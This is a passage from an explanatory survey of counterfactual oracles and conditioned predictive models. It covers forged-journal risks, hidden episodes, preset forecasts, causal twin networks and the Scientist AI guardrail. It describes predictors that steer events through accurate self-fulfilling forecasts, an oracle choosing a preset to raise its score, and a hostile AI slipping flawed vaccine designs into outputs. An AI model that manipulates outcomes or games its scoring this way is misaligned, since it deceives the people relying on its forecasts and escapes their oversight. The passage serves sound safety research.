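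The model may instead treat the opening as a test or a prompt, since its training data contain many prompts written for AI systems. It might then continue by writing a longer prompt. Hiding that the text is a prompt is hard because some things are much easier to check than to fake. A real journal from 2050 might print the factors of a number that nobody can factor today. The model could check these factors by multiplying them, but the developer cannot supply them. The developer can omit such details, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could be sure of omitting them all. They are more hopeful about a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the text were real. They are unsure whether training produces such a model, but note that companies need one anyway to sell a useful product.

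The explanation that worries them most is that an AI wrote the article. In one of their tests, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an essay on the future of AI and named "an AI writer" as its author at the end. They expect this problem to get worse as AI systems improve, and compare it to chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a machine. Similarly, the better the malaria article has to be, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, whatever the editorial says about learning machines.

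If that author is a hostile AI system, the model will write what such a system would want people to read, for example a vaccine design with a hidden flaw. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is dangerous even if the model is not especially capable, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

### When the description is too unlikely

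Bayes' rule shows why the wrong explanation can become the most probable one after the model has read the opening. An explanation's probability is then its prior probability times the chance that it would produce such an opening, divided by the sum of these products for all explanations. The numbers below are invented. The rest of the prior probability belongs to ordinary explanations that would almost never produce this opening.

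| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the opening | Probability after the opening | Chance of supporting records | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is impossible and people wrote the article | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 4.5% | 1 in 2 | 33% |
| Fiction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 45.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| A test or prompt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 45.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
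| A hostile AI system forged it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 1 | 66% |

Given only the opening, the model would continue it as fiction or as more of a prompt about 90% of the time. Adding supporting records, such as reviews and endorsements, nearly rules out both possibilities. But the records aren't evidence against a forger who can fake them too, so the probability of a forgery rises to 66%. More records would raise it further, because a competent forger would include records that a real journal might lack.

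Hubinger and colleagues describe a floor on the probability of a hostile author. If a hostile system can fake anything the developer might ask for, no description of the future can push that probability below the probability that such a system already exists. In the worst case, the system knows in advance what the developer will write and is certain to forge it. The honest explanation then has a probability of about 1 in 2,000, using the numbers in the table.

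The calculation describes what an ideal predictor would do. In an online discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, one of its co-authors wrote that they didn't expect a real model to carry out such inferences literally, and called them "just conceptual handles". A real model could do better or worse than the table shows, and nobody can read its priors directly.

### Lowering the probability of a hostile author

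One remedy is to set the described world in the past, when a hidden superintelligence was far less plausible. If the prior probability of one falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of the honest explanation rises to 96%. The developer could train the model only on old text and then describe events between the last document and the present, but this limits both the data and the range of questions. The developer could instead train on everything and describe an altered past, but the training data would then contradict the description. For example, documents up to 2022 contain overwhelming evidence that no nuclear war took place in 2020, so a description of one looks like fiction or forgery to a model trained on them.

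Even a model trained on old text has evidence of one later fact, that somebody built it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model using this fact might predict only histories that lead to its own creation, even when asked about a world where AI is impossible.

The developer could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict any. But a few missed documents would be enough to teach it otherwise, and a hostile system could get people to write its text for it.

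A developer could also ask for less. A modest improvement on an existing vaccine needs no superhuman author, and a large project could be split into many such requests. The requests have to be separate, because if the developer fed the results back in, a year of research appearing overnight would itself be suspicious. The risk also grows with the number of requests. If each has an independent 1% chance of a hostile author, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred does. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the method cannot safely produce anything beyond what some group of people could have written, so it would no longer be enough once developers needed more than that.

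No description helps if the model assigns a high probability to its training data coming from a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation could put any document in it. Hubinger and colleagues think that solving this would probably require tools for inspecting what the model has learned. With much better tools, a developer might be able to directly set the model's internal representation of whether AI exists, instead of writing a convincing journal.

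### How the other world came to be

If the model treats the journal as real, it still has to infer why AI is impossible. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of this kind of inference. If a model has little information about Hubinger and reads that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it also has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that he left because of an earthquake.

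The journal's editorial could result from a law of nature, a war that destroyed the chip factories or a worldwide ban. The model will favour whichever explanation is most plausible given the text, which may not be the one the developer intended. Suppose the company from the toy model would earn 7 in a world that is like ours except that learning machines don't work, and 2 in a world without chip factories. If the two are equally probable, the average forecast is 4.5, which is wrong in both worlds.

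The developer can avoid this by naming the cause. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster at the chip factories, a solar flare or even a nuclear war that leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events are more probable than a new law of nature, so the description is more believable. But they delay AI instead of making it impossible. They also change much else about the world, which matters more if the developer wants a forecast of a company's earnings than if it wants a vaccine.

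Hubinger and colleagues also considered describing the hidden-answer world to the language model, which would avoid waiting for labels. But the developer can only give the model a report of the random draw, which a hostile system could have forged, and other predictive models would still influence that world. They therefore concluded that the description probably has to rule out powerful AI systems. They were generally pessimistic about describing a world where predictors are ignored, and only somewhat more hopeful about describing one without predictors.

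### What the model has to generalise

The method assumes that a model that has learned to predict factual text will also predict correctly in worlds that supplied none of its training text. Training cannot test this assumption, because every existing document comes from our world. Two models can have the same error on all of those documents even if one works out what would really happen without AI and the other reproduces what our novelists would write about it.

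Hudson and Treutlein suspect that training may even favour the wrong model. Nobody can check counterfactual outcomes, so training may produce a model that predicts an easier but less accurate version of the other world. A deceptive model would have more freedom for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues suggest at least checking whether the predicted world changes in ways that fit what people know about ours, but admit this is a fuzzy test.

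The models people use are also no longer pure predictors of text, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that this training only selects one kind of document for the model to predict, such as the writings of a helpful assistant. If the training instead makes the model pursue high ratings, a description of another world no longer determines what the model tries to write.

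They proposed an experiment that could test part of the assumption. Researchers would take a passage from a textbook on electromagnetism, change the number of spatial dimensions to seven, and ask a model to continue the passage. The model might write science fiction, reproduce the original textbook, or derive the correct physics for seven dimensions. Nobody has observed a seven-dimensional world, but a physicist can work out the right answer.

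### Tests with answers that researchers can check

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 use invented premises whose consequences follow by rule. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) changes one fact in a network of facts and asks questions that take two steps to answer. For example, if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, which country would it be in? Models often either ignored the premise and answered France, or stuck so closely to it that they failed to use their other knowledge, such as where Rome is. Prompting strategies didn't remove these errors, and simple fine-tuning (further training on examples) taught shortcuts or damaged the model's stored knowledge. Training on counterfactual text from the start helped, but could make the model worse at factual tasks.

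Predicting the no-oracle world requires the same combination on a far larger scale, because the model has to drop everything that depends on AI and keep the rest. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), which tests logical reasoning in invented worlds, notes that larger models often rely on stored facts even when a premise contradicts them. If so, more capable models will not necessarily be better at this task.

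A counterfactual can also concern a case that has already turned out one way, as in the driving episodes that Zhang and colleagues replayed. Predicting it requires inferring hidden facts, such as a car waiting in a side street, from the rest of the recording. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) studies this kind of inference in language models with artificial data, where the researchers can compute the true answer. For example, if the rule is y = 2x + u, and x = 3 gave y = 7, then u must be 1, so x = 5 would have given y = 11. No rule is known for the no-oracle world, and there are no examples from which a model could learn one.

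Another group of tests requires models to ignore everything after a certain date. The premise that later events haven't happened yet is invented, but the answers can be checked because the earlier world was real. A prompt quoted in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the date on which the model's memory ends and tells it to assume that it never learned anything later, however obvious. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), one question is about a rule adopted after Britain left the European Union. A model that correctly answers as of a date before the 2016 referendum should say that there is no such requirement.

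*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applies this to forecasting, with nine models and 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments between 2023 and 2025. The paper averages three answers from each model to each question. It compares questions resolved before and after the end of each model's training data, and concludes that telling a model to forget doesn't work. As Zhang and Stadie showed, a gap between the two sets of questions doesn't prove leakage. The result is still discouraging for the no-oracle world, because a model that can't set aside one election result on request is unlikely to set aside the whole history of AI.

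### Tests without a correct answer

The test closest to the developer's query comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*. They collected 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Six language models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-5.4 graded them. It broke each answer into claimed causes and effects and counted how many of the links between them the text supported. It also rated each answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer stayed faithful to the premise.

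The average of the two grades ranged from 51.99% for GLM-5.1 to 64.62% for GPT-5.5. Some answers reverted to real-world assumptions. All six models got lower grades on questions about history and society than on those about science and technology. For GPT-5.5, the share of supported links fell from 72.77% to 57.38%. This gap is a bad sign for oracles, because forecasts influence outcomes mainly through society.

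Wang and colleagues grade the explanation instead of the outcome, because nobody can say what would have happened without smartphones. Their grades therefore don't measure accuracy, and a model could get full marks for a coherent, faithful and completely wrong history. A smaller problem is that the grader comes from the same company as the best-scoring model, which may have helped that model.

*From Script to Stage* (2025) has the same difficulty with a simulated Cuban missile crisis. Language models played the leaders over 13 days, and the researchers forced Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Small clashes broke out between 23 and 24 October, and the simulation ended in a limited conflict instead of peace. The simulated decisions scored 50.88 and 66.30 on two measures of similarity to the historical ones. The scores measure the departure from history, but there is no record of a hardline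 Kennedy against which to check whether the departure was accurate.

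## Computing the counterfactual from a causal model

A developer who describes the no-oracle world to a language model relies on it to infer the right differences from the text. The developer could instead learn a causal model of the actual world, which is a set of rules for what affects what, then change one rule in the model and compute what follows. But the rules come from a world with oracles, so the result is right only if the rules left unchanged still hold in the changed world.

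### Two copies of the world

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, with arrows from causes to effects, a square for each decision and a diamond for each reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to compare proposals for safe AI. When people act on a system's answers before the label arrives, the diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world and another from there to the reward, so the system can earn reward with answers that change the world.

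A counterfactual oracle can be drawn as a twin network, a causal diagram that contains two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy. The reward depends only on the answer and the counterfactual copy. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world, because the answer affects only the actual copy.

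For the toy company, both copies have the baseline b = 6. If the oracle answers o, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6o in the actual copy and 6 in the other. The reward is −(6 − o)², so the best answer is 6. The two copies must also share any unrecorded factors. If a strike cuts the baseline to 5, it must do so in both. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this the same-world constraint and notes that comparing two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the decision if hidden background factors differ between them.

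The diagram defines the reward, but the reward can't be measured directly because nobody can observe the second copy. Everitt and colleagues refer to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) for a training procedure, which uses Armstrong's hidden episodes. Publishing the answer removes the arrow from the world to the reward, and hiding the answer removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so the oracle never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

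A missing arrow is still an assumption about a physical machine, and it can be wrong. The same paper mentions that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, even though a diagram of the game would probably have no arrow from the player's moves to the program.

### A blank screen that exists only in the model

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* computes the counterfactual copy inside the oracle. He calls the real environment the learning world and the computed one the planning world. Applied to the company, his construction works like this:

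1. In the learning world, the oracle's only action is to display text on a screen. After each time step, a program records the earlier state of the world, the displayed text and the new state.
2. A learning algorithm turns this record into a predictor, L. Given a state and a displayed text, L gives the probabilities of the possible next states.
3. Somebody asks what the company will earn two time steps from now.
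4. The computer sets up a planning world that starts in the current state and develops according to L. Whatever answer the oracle is considering, the people in the planning world see a blank screen.
5. L predicts that the company will earn 6 in that world.
6. The computer scores possible answers against this result. With squared error, an answer of 6 scores 0 and an answer of 7.8 scores −3.24.
7. The oracle displays 6 in the learning world, where everybody can read it. The company earns 7.8, and the program adds this to the record.

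Here the 7.8 is a label for L, not for the answer. L uses it to learn what happens after the screen shows 6, so published quarters are useful training data, even though the hidden-episode procedure discards them.

L must predict what follows a blank screen, but if the oracle always answers, the record contains no blank screens. One of the two sources of data Holtman suggests is to blank the real screen at random, which brings back hidden episodes, though perhaps fewer of them. Suppose publication scales the baselines of all 26 companies by the same unknown factor. From one hidden quarter at the company that earns 4.2 + 0.6o when its forecast is public, the developer would learn that its hidden baseline is 6, so the factor is 4.2/6 = 0.7. The developer could then work out the other 25 baselines from published data. Real companies would react differently from one another, so real developers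 would need more hidden quarters.

The other source is earlier occasions when the oracle answered an unrelated question. If the screen showed a rainfall forecast, it gave investors no more information about the company than a blank screen would have. These labels take no extra work to collect, but nobody chose the occasions at random. Suppose people ask about the company only in quarters when it launches a product, and its baseline is 6 in those quarters and 5 in the others. L would then learn 5 from the quarters when nobody asked. The developer can correct for product launches if the record includes them, but not for unrecorded reasons for asking.

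Holtman points out that L might also fit every observation in the record without using the displayed text, for example by storing the next state for each past state in a giant table. If the oracle has always displayed 6 in the company's current situation, the table will contain 7.8 for that situation, and the planning world will give 7.8 even with a blank screen. The oracle will then display 7.8, and as the table updates, the forecasts will climb to 10.5, just as they did under repeated retraining. Holtman expects that a preference for simpler predictors will usually prevent this if the record is large, especially if it includes random actions.

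L also has to predict how people react to an oracle that stays silent. Holtman mentions that in simulations of another of his designs, the people in the planning world had no working terminal for correcting the machine and ended up physically attacking it. A blank screen may not matter much for two time steps, but over five years the people in the planning world, like real users, may well build another oracle.

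If the planning world starts as a readable list of objects, the developer can change more than the screen. Holtman suggests editing the list to add a barrier around the oracle's computer, or to give people weapons they don't really have. A developer could presumably delete every oracle in the same way. That would come closer to the no-oracle world than blanking one screen does, but it wouldn't remove people's memories of oracles or the effects of old forecasts.

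### Assuming that the answer stays hidden

In Armstrong's version for a plain sequence predictor, a special message in the oracle's data marks each episode in which its answer stays hidden. The oracle predicts what would come next if the message appeared now. For an oracle that gets no such message but has a causal model of the world, he suggests using the model to compute E(F | h, E), the expected value of the outcome F given everything observed so far, h, and the event E that the answer stays hidden.

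The same model can compute the outcome without assuming E. The difference between the two results shows how much the oracle's answer could influence events. This difference is 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 for the company and zero for rainfall.

The developer has to define E carefully, because assuming that an answer went unread can change what else is likely. Suppose the coin hides 1% of answers and power cuts stop publication in another 0.1% of quarters, in which the company earns only 2. Given only that nobody read the answer, expected earnings are (0.01 × 6 + 0.001 × 2) / 0.011, or about 5.6. Without the coin, a power cut would be the only explanation for an unread answer, and expected earnings would fall to 2. Getting 6 requires setting the coin to "hide" in the model and leaving everything else alone.

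Armstrong also gives a more general rule. The developer picks a default action â, and readers in the model respond as if the oracle had taken it, while the score depends on the oracle's real answer a. If b is what people read, the oracle maximises

Σ P(b = β | â) × E[S(F, a) | b = β, a],

where the sum covers every value β that b can take. With a blank screen as the default, the best answer for the company is 6. With a published forecast of 5 as the default, it is 7.2, the right answer for a stand-in oracle that always forecasts 5.

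### A preset forecast that the developer can publish

The stand-in's forecast is something that a developer can actually publish, whereas nobody can make oracles impossible. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study essentially the same target for another purpose. They want to estimate how a new predictor, such as a bank's model of who will default, would affect outcomes before anybody uses it. Their target is

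E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome Y for a case with features x if somebody sets the published prediction to ŷ. In one version of their model, the outcome is some function of the features plus a constant times the published prediction. The toy company has this form, and with b = 6 and a preset forecast of 5, its target is again 7.2.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the data do not in general determine this target if the published prediction is always the same function of the features. A model that ignores the published prediction, like Holtman's table, fits just as well. The data do determine the target if predictions are partly random and the prediction of interest has some chance of being published whatever the features are.

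Hudson and Treutlein proposed the stand-in without a training procedure, but this result supports publishing the stand-in's forecast on randomly chosen questions. That is an inference from the two works, not a published method. The procedure is the same as for hidden episodes, except that in the chosen 1% of quarters the computer publishes the stand-in's forecast of 5 in the oracle's usual format instead of publishing nothing. The company then earns 7.2, and the program scores the oracle's sealed answer against that figure, so the oracle learns to answer 7.2. When people read this answer, the company earns 8.52, because the oracle is still predicting a world where they read the stand-in's forecast instead.

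Published data alone cannot settle whether the company's unread baseline is 6 or 4.2, but both explanations give 7.2 for a published forecast of 5. A developer might therefore not need to publish 5 to learn its effect. If the company earns 8.4 after a forecast of 7 and 9.0 after a forecast of 8, extending the line through those points down to 5 gives 7.2. This assumes the line stays straight, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution about predictions far from those in the data. They also note that adding random noise to published predictions, as some privacy methods do, provides the necessary variation.

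They also prove that rounding can replace randomness in some cases. If the oracle publishes only "high" or "low", companies just above and just below the cut-off get different forecasts but are otherwise nearly alike. This works only if the forecast's effect adds to the effects of everything else, as it does for the toy company.

The researchers tested these ideas on census income data with simulated reactions to the predictions. When the published predictions had no randomness or other helpful structure, giving them to the model as an input made it worse at predicting outcomes under a new predictor. With random or rounded predictions, the model transferred well. These results support the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real people would respond, because the researchers chose how the simulated outcomes would react.

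All of these methods need a record of both what the oracle published and what happened afterwards, a point that *Performative Prediction* (2023) also stresses. Its example is an early-warning system for dropouts. If the system works, predicting that somebody will drop out helps to prevent it.

The same example shows how staging could harm people. If the preset forecast is "low risk", a student who needed help may not get it. A preset flood forecast could be worse than a hidden one, because people without a forecast at least know they have none. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list user welfare and the value of the service among the reasons not to randomise predictions. For a lender, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which they say regulation currently rules out. A developer could announce that one forecast in a hundred is preset, without revealing which. This would be more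 honest, and readers would still treat all the forecasts alike.

### Who chooses the preset

The bank run example shows why Hudson and Treutlein warn against letting the oracle choose the preset. An oracle that predicts correctly has an expected quadratic score of 0.82 if the preset is 10%, but 0.90 if it is 100%, because a run is then 94.6% likely and the outcome is more certain. An oracle that maximised its score would therefore choose 100% over 10%. It would then answer 94.6%, and publishing that answer would make a run 92.6% likely.

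People have to make the choice instead, and they should make it before the oracle receives the question. They should also have no stake in the outcome, because whoever picks 10% or 100% largely decides what the public will read about the bank. Hudson and Treutlein think specifying a particular stand-in could be quite easy.

But a simple rule for choosing the preset can still let the oracle's influence back in. Suppose the preset starts at 5 and afterwards equals the company's latest earnings. The oracle's first answer is 7.2, and when people read it, the company earns 8.52. With 8.52 as the next preset, the right answer is 9.31, and the company earns 9.79. The answers keep rising toward the fixed point of 10.5. A constant preset avoids this, as does one taken from records that predate oracles.

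### Replaying the same start

Recent work on world models, which predict what follows from an action, shows how much easier the problem is when a simulator can return to the same starting point. In *UWM-JEPA* (2026), the simulator starts from a saved state during training and runs forward under a newly drawn sequence of actions, and the result is the label the model has to predict. Different actions lead to different labels from the same start, so a model that ignores the actions makes errors. After this training, the part of the model that depends on actions was about as strong as the part that doesn't, with a ratio of 1.00 ± 0.15 over three runs. Training this way would correct the fault in Holtman's table.

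A simulated economy could provide labels for an oracle in the same way. The developer would save the state at the start of a quarter and run the quarter four times from there: with a published forecast of 6, with a blank screen, with the preset forecast of 5, and with every oracle deleted. If the simulator followed the toy model, the first three labels would be 7.8, 6 and 7.2. The fourth would come from a no-oracle world, which no experiment on the real economy can provide. The developer could use the simulator to test whether a training method works, but the fourth label would be evidence about the real company only if the programmer's rules for investors without oracles were right.

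Without a simulator, the observed outcome can still improve a counterfactual prediction. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat that steers through a hidden current. To predict where the boat would have ended up on another heading, the method takes its observed position, which already includes the effect of the current, and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. On four simulated systems, this method explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%, with no counterfactual training data. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that predictions for driving videos improved substantially when the models also received footage of what had really happened next.

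Suppose the company publishes a forecast of 6 and earns 8.3 instead of the expected 7.8. The boat method estimates that without publication it would have earned 8.3 + (6 − 7.8) = 6.5. This is correct if the surprise would have added 0.5 with or without publication. But if the surprise came from a rise in the baseline, which publication scales by 0.7, then the baseline rose by 0.71 and the correct answer is 6.71. For a preset forecast of 5, the method estimates earnings of 8.3 + (7.2 − 7.8) = 7.7, which is correct in this case too because publishing either forecast scales the baseline by 0.7.

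The paper proves that the method's error depends on how much the effect of an action varies with the hidden disturbance, and that this variation is small over short periods in many physical systems. This does not apply to investors reacting to a forecast over three months. The method also needs a model that already predicts 6 for an unread forecast, so it cannot replace the hidden episodes from which the model learned to make that prediction.

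### Rules learned in a world with oracles

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that people's reactions depend on the published prediction, not on which predictor made it. That assumption is doubtful for a stand-in. Readers trust its forecast of 5 in a staged quarter because 99 forecasts in 100 come from a capable oracle. If a stand-in forecast 5 every quarter for years, they would presumably stop paying attention. If their reaction fell from 0.6 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the company would earn 4.7 instead of 7.2. Staging therefore gives a label that is correct for one substituted forecast but may be wrong for a world in which the stand-in has replaced the oracle.

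The same assumption matters more when the developer removes oracles altogether. Suppose, as before, that the company earns 6 in hidden quarters because investors are waiting for a forecast, but would earn 7 if oracles had never existed. The developer can delete the oracles from the second copy in the twin diagram, from Holtman's planning world or from Armstrong's causal model. All three methods still give 6, because the rules come from the behavior of investors who were waiting. The rules exactly predict the outcomes of hidden, staged and published quarters, so the developer can't detect the error from any label.

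A developer could look for signs of this error by comparing markets. Suppose that in three otherwise similar markets, 90%, 60% and 30% of investors use oracles, and comparable companies earn 6.1, 6.4 and 6.7 in hidden quarters. This trend would show that the rule depends on how common oracles are, and extending it gives an estimate of 7 for a market where nobody uses them. That estimate still wouldn't be a label from the no-oracle world, because investors in these markets who don't use oracles know that others do, and they trade at prices those others helped to set.

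## Training without feedback from deployment

LawZero, an AI safety organisation, is developing the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. The predictor forecasts the actual world, so it needs no labels from a world without oracles. It is supposed to be safe because nothing in its training depends on the effects of a published forecast. A predictor trained this way is never rewarded for changing a company's earnings, though it may forecast them wrongly.

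### A frozen dataset

The central part of the Scientist AI design is the Predictor, a model that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true. To explain what could go wrong, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who has to forecast the World Cup. The player can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

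Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the training process but no finished system. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers collect data up to some date and freeze them.
2. A program marks each item as a fact or as something that somebody said. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what and when, so a false claim about a flat Earth enters the data as a true record of a statement.
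3. Training starts from a random network, because a language model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up their goals.
4. The algorithm moves the network's probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior. These are the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the frozen data and a prior, meaning a set of probabilities chosen before seeing any data.
5. Developers publish forecasts only after training, and the effects of those forecasts never enter the same training run.

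Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it selects a model for the effects of its published forecasts. This rules out rewarding answers that users like. It also rules out publishing forecasts from several versions of the model and keeping the version whose forecasts came true most often.

Honest training of this kind doesn't settle the questions that past data leave open. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. Suppose the records come only from quarters with a published forecast, and they fit two theories equally well. In one, the company would earn 6 without a forecast, and in the other it would earn 4.2. If the prior gives the theories equal weight, the Predictor's expected value is 5.1. That is wrong under either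 theory, although the Predictor's full answer would show the uncertainty.

The prior may also favour the wrong explanation. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one example, a prior that gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. In the toy company, the baseline is 6 and publication multiplies it by 0.7, but a baseline of 4.2 that publication does not affect takes fewer words to describe.

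### Steering with accurate forecasts

A predictor can steer events while all its forecasts are accurate, so no accuracy score would reveal the steering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and any published value from 25% to 75% becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore bring the point to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the point is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

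The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses rearrangements of the future that leave the past alone and preserve every probability in the prior. Training must treat a predictor and its rearranged version alike. In the example, one such rearrangement swaps left and right. A predictor that respects this symmetry and forecasts 75% at +3 has to forecast 25% at −3, which pushes the point away from +10, so it can't steer towards +10 from both sides. It could still hold the point at 0, because that policy is its own mirror image and the definition does not rule it out.

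It isn't clear how much the definition would rule out in a real economy. A bank's survival and its collapse, for example, are not symmetric, because they have different probabilities and lead to very different futures. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they don't analyse how many there are. They also admit that it would be difficult to certify from a model's behaviour that its training was invariant.

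### From many estimates to one forecast

The Predictor has to estimate what each possible announcement would cause. For different values of q, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it how likely an event would be "if you were to output q as the answer to this query". For the toy company, the correct estimates are earnings of 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and 10.5 after a forecast of 10.5. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem".

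Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat the announcement as an intervention, something imposed from outside, instead of as evidence. Otherwise, the announcement "a run on this bank is 90% likely" might lead it to infer that the bank is already in trouble. When treated as an intervention, the announcement changes only the Predictor's estimates of what happens afterwards, such as how many customers withdraw their money. To help it learn such effects, developers could set up small situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and add the results to the dataset before freezing it.

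A separate program, the Scaffold, uses these estimates to choose what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the statement in question and x is the background information. A forecast that meets this condition is a fixed point according to the Predictor. If there is none, the Scaffold can choose a forecast that comes close.

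Economists once disputed whether a public prediction could be correct. According to Heitzig, Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, and in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, as well as Simon, answered him with a mathematical theorem about fixed points. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several.

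For the bank in the first section, the Scaffold would find fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues want explicit, audited rules to decide between them, and they allow a rule that selects the forecast with the least predicted harm, which would be 10%. Four months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the Scaffold would publish 60%, and the bank would face a 60% chance of a run when it could have faced 10%. Both rules keep the choice out of the trained model, but the people who write the rule largely decide what happens to the bank, even if their rule ignores consequences.

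### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The Scaffold also has a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event H, and a Predictor estimates how likely H is both if the Scaffold releases an answer and if it releases nothing. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the guardrail blocks it. In an example from LawZero, somebody asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so it blocks the answer.

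A Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could let dangerous answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that training produces one. They measure risk in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise in risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70. A Predictor Q is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. At every training step t, the bound is

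ν_t{Q : Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at step t. The right side comes from sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. After training, no band can have a dangerous share above C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't exceed it either. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

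The usefulness of the bound depends mostly on whether C_bad and R_shell are small. If C_bad were a billion, the same R_shell would give a bound of 1, which every probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal in favour of dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only through an accidental correlation with something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data.

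They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

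A single network's errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one flaw, such as failing to recognise slow emotional manipulation, causes all 10,000 errors, and one Predictor in a million has it. Then at least one Predictor in a million is dangerous, which is vastly more than the illustration suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their estimate can fail if the dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error. Nobody can currently calculate R_shell or C_bad for a real system. Searching for dangerous Predictors and finding none would not prove that R_shell is small, although finding many would refute that claim.

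The guardrail needs a further assumption, because it checks answers one at a time. Suppose the background risk of H is 1% and each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If the effects add up, the total increase is 10, which raises the risk to about 99.6%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore assume that even the ideal posterior is safe over a whole period of use, and they say developers must check this for each deployment. For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, they offer a weaker result. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is behind the guardrail. This result doesn't cover the imperfect versions that developers can actually build.

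The bound also measures harm by the posterior's estimates, not by what would really happen. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, a Predictor can cause harm without counting as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, rigged datasets or priors, and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. They leave the safety of interacting Predictors, and of AI agents built on a Predictor, to future work.

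### What goes into the next dataset

Bengio and colleagues say that developers may add the observed effects of published forecasts to a larger dataset and use it for a later training run. Each run still uses frozen data, but the data come from a world that earlier Predictors influenced. A calculation with the toy company, which is not from their paper, shows what can result.

The first dataset contains no forecasts by a Predictor, so the model has to infer how people will react to them from similar past cases. Suppose it uses people's reactions to human analysts and estimates that the company will earn 5.4 + 0.2o after a forecast of o. The true figure is still 4.2 + 0.6o. In each run, the Scaffold publishes the forecast that is self-consistent according to the Predictor's estimates, and the developers add the result to the next dataset.

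| Training run | Estimated earnings after a forecast of o | Published forecast | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 + 0.2o | 6.75 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 6.9 + 0.2o | 8.63 | 9.38 |
| 3 | 4.2 + 0.6o | 10.5 | 10.5 |

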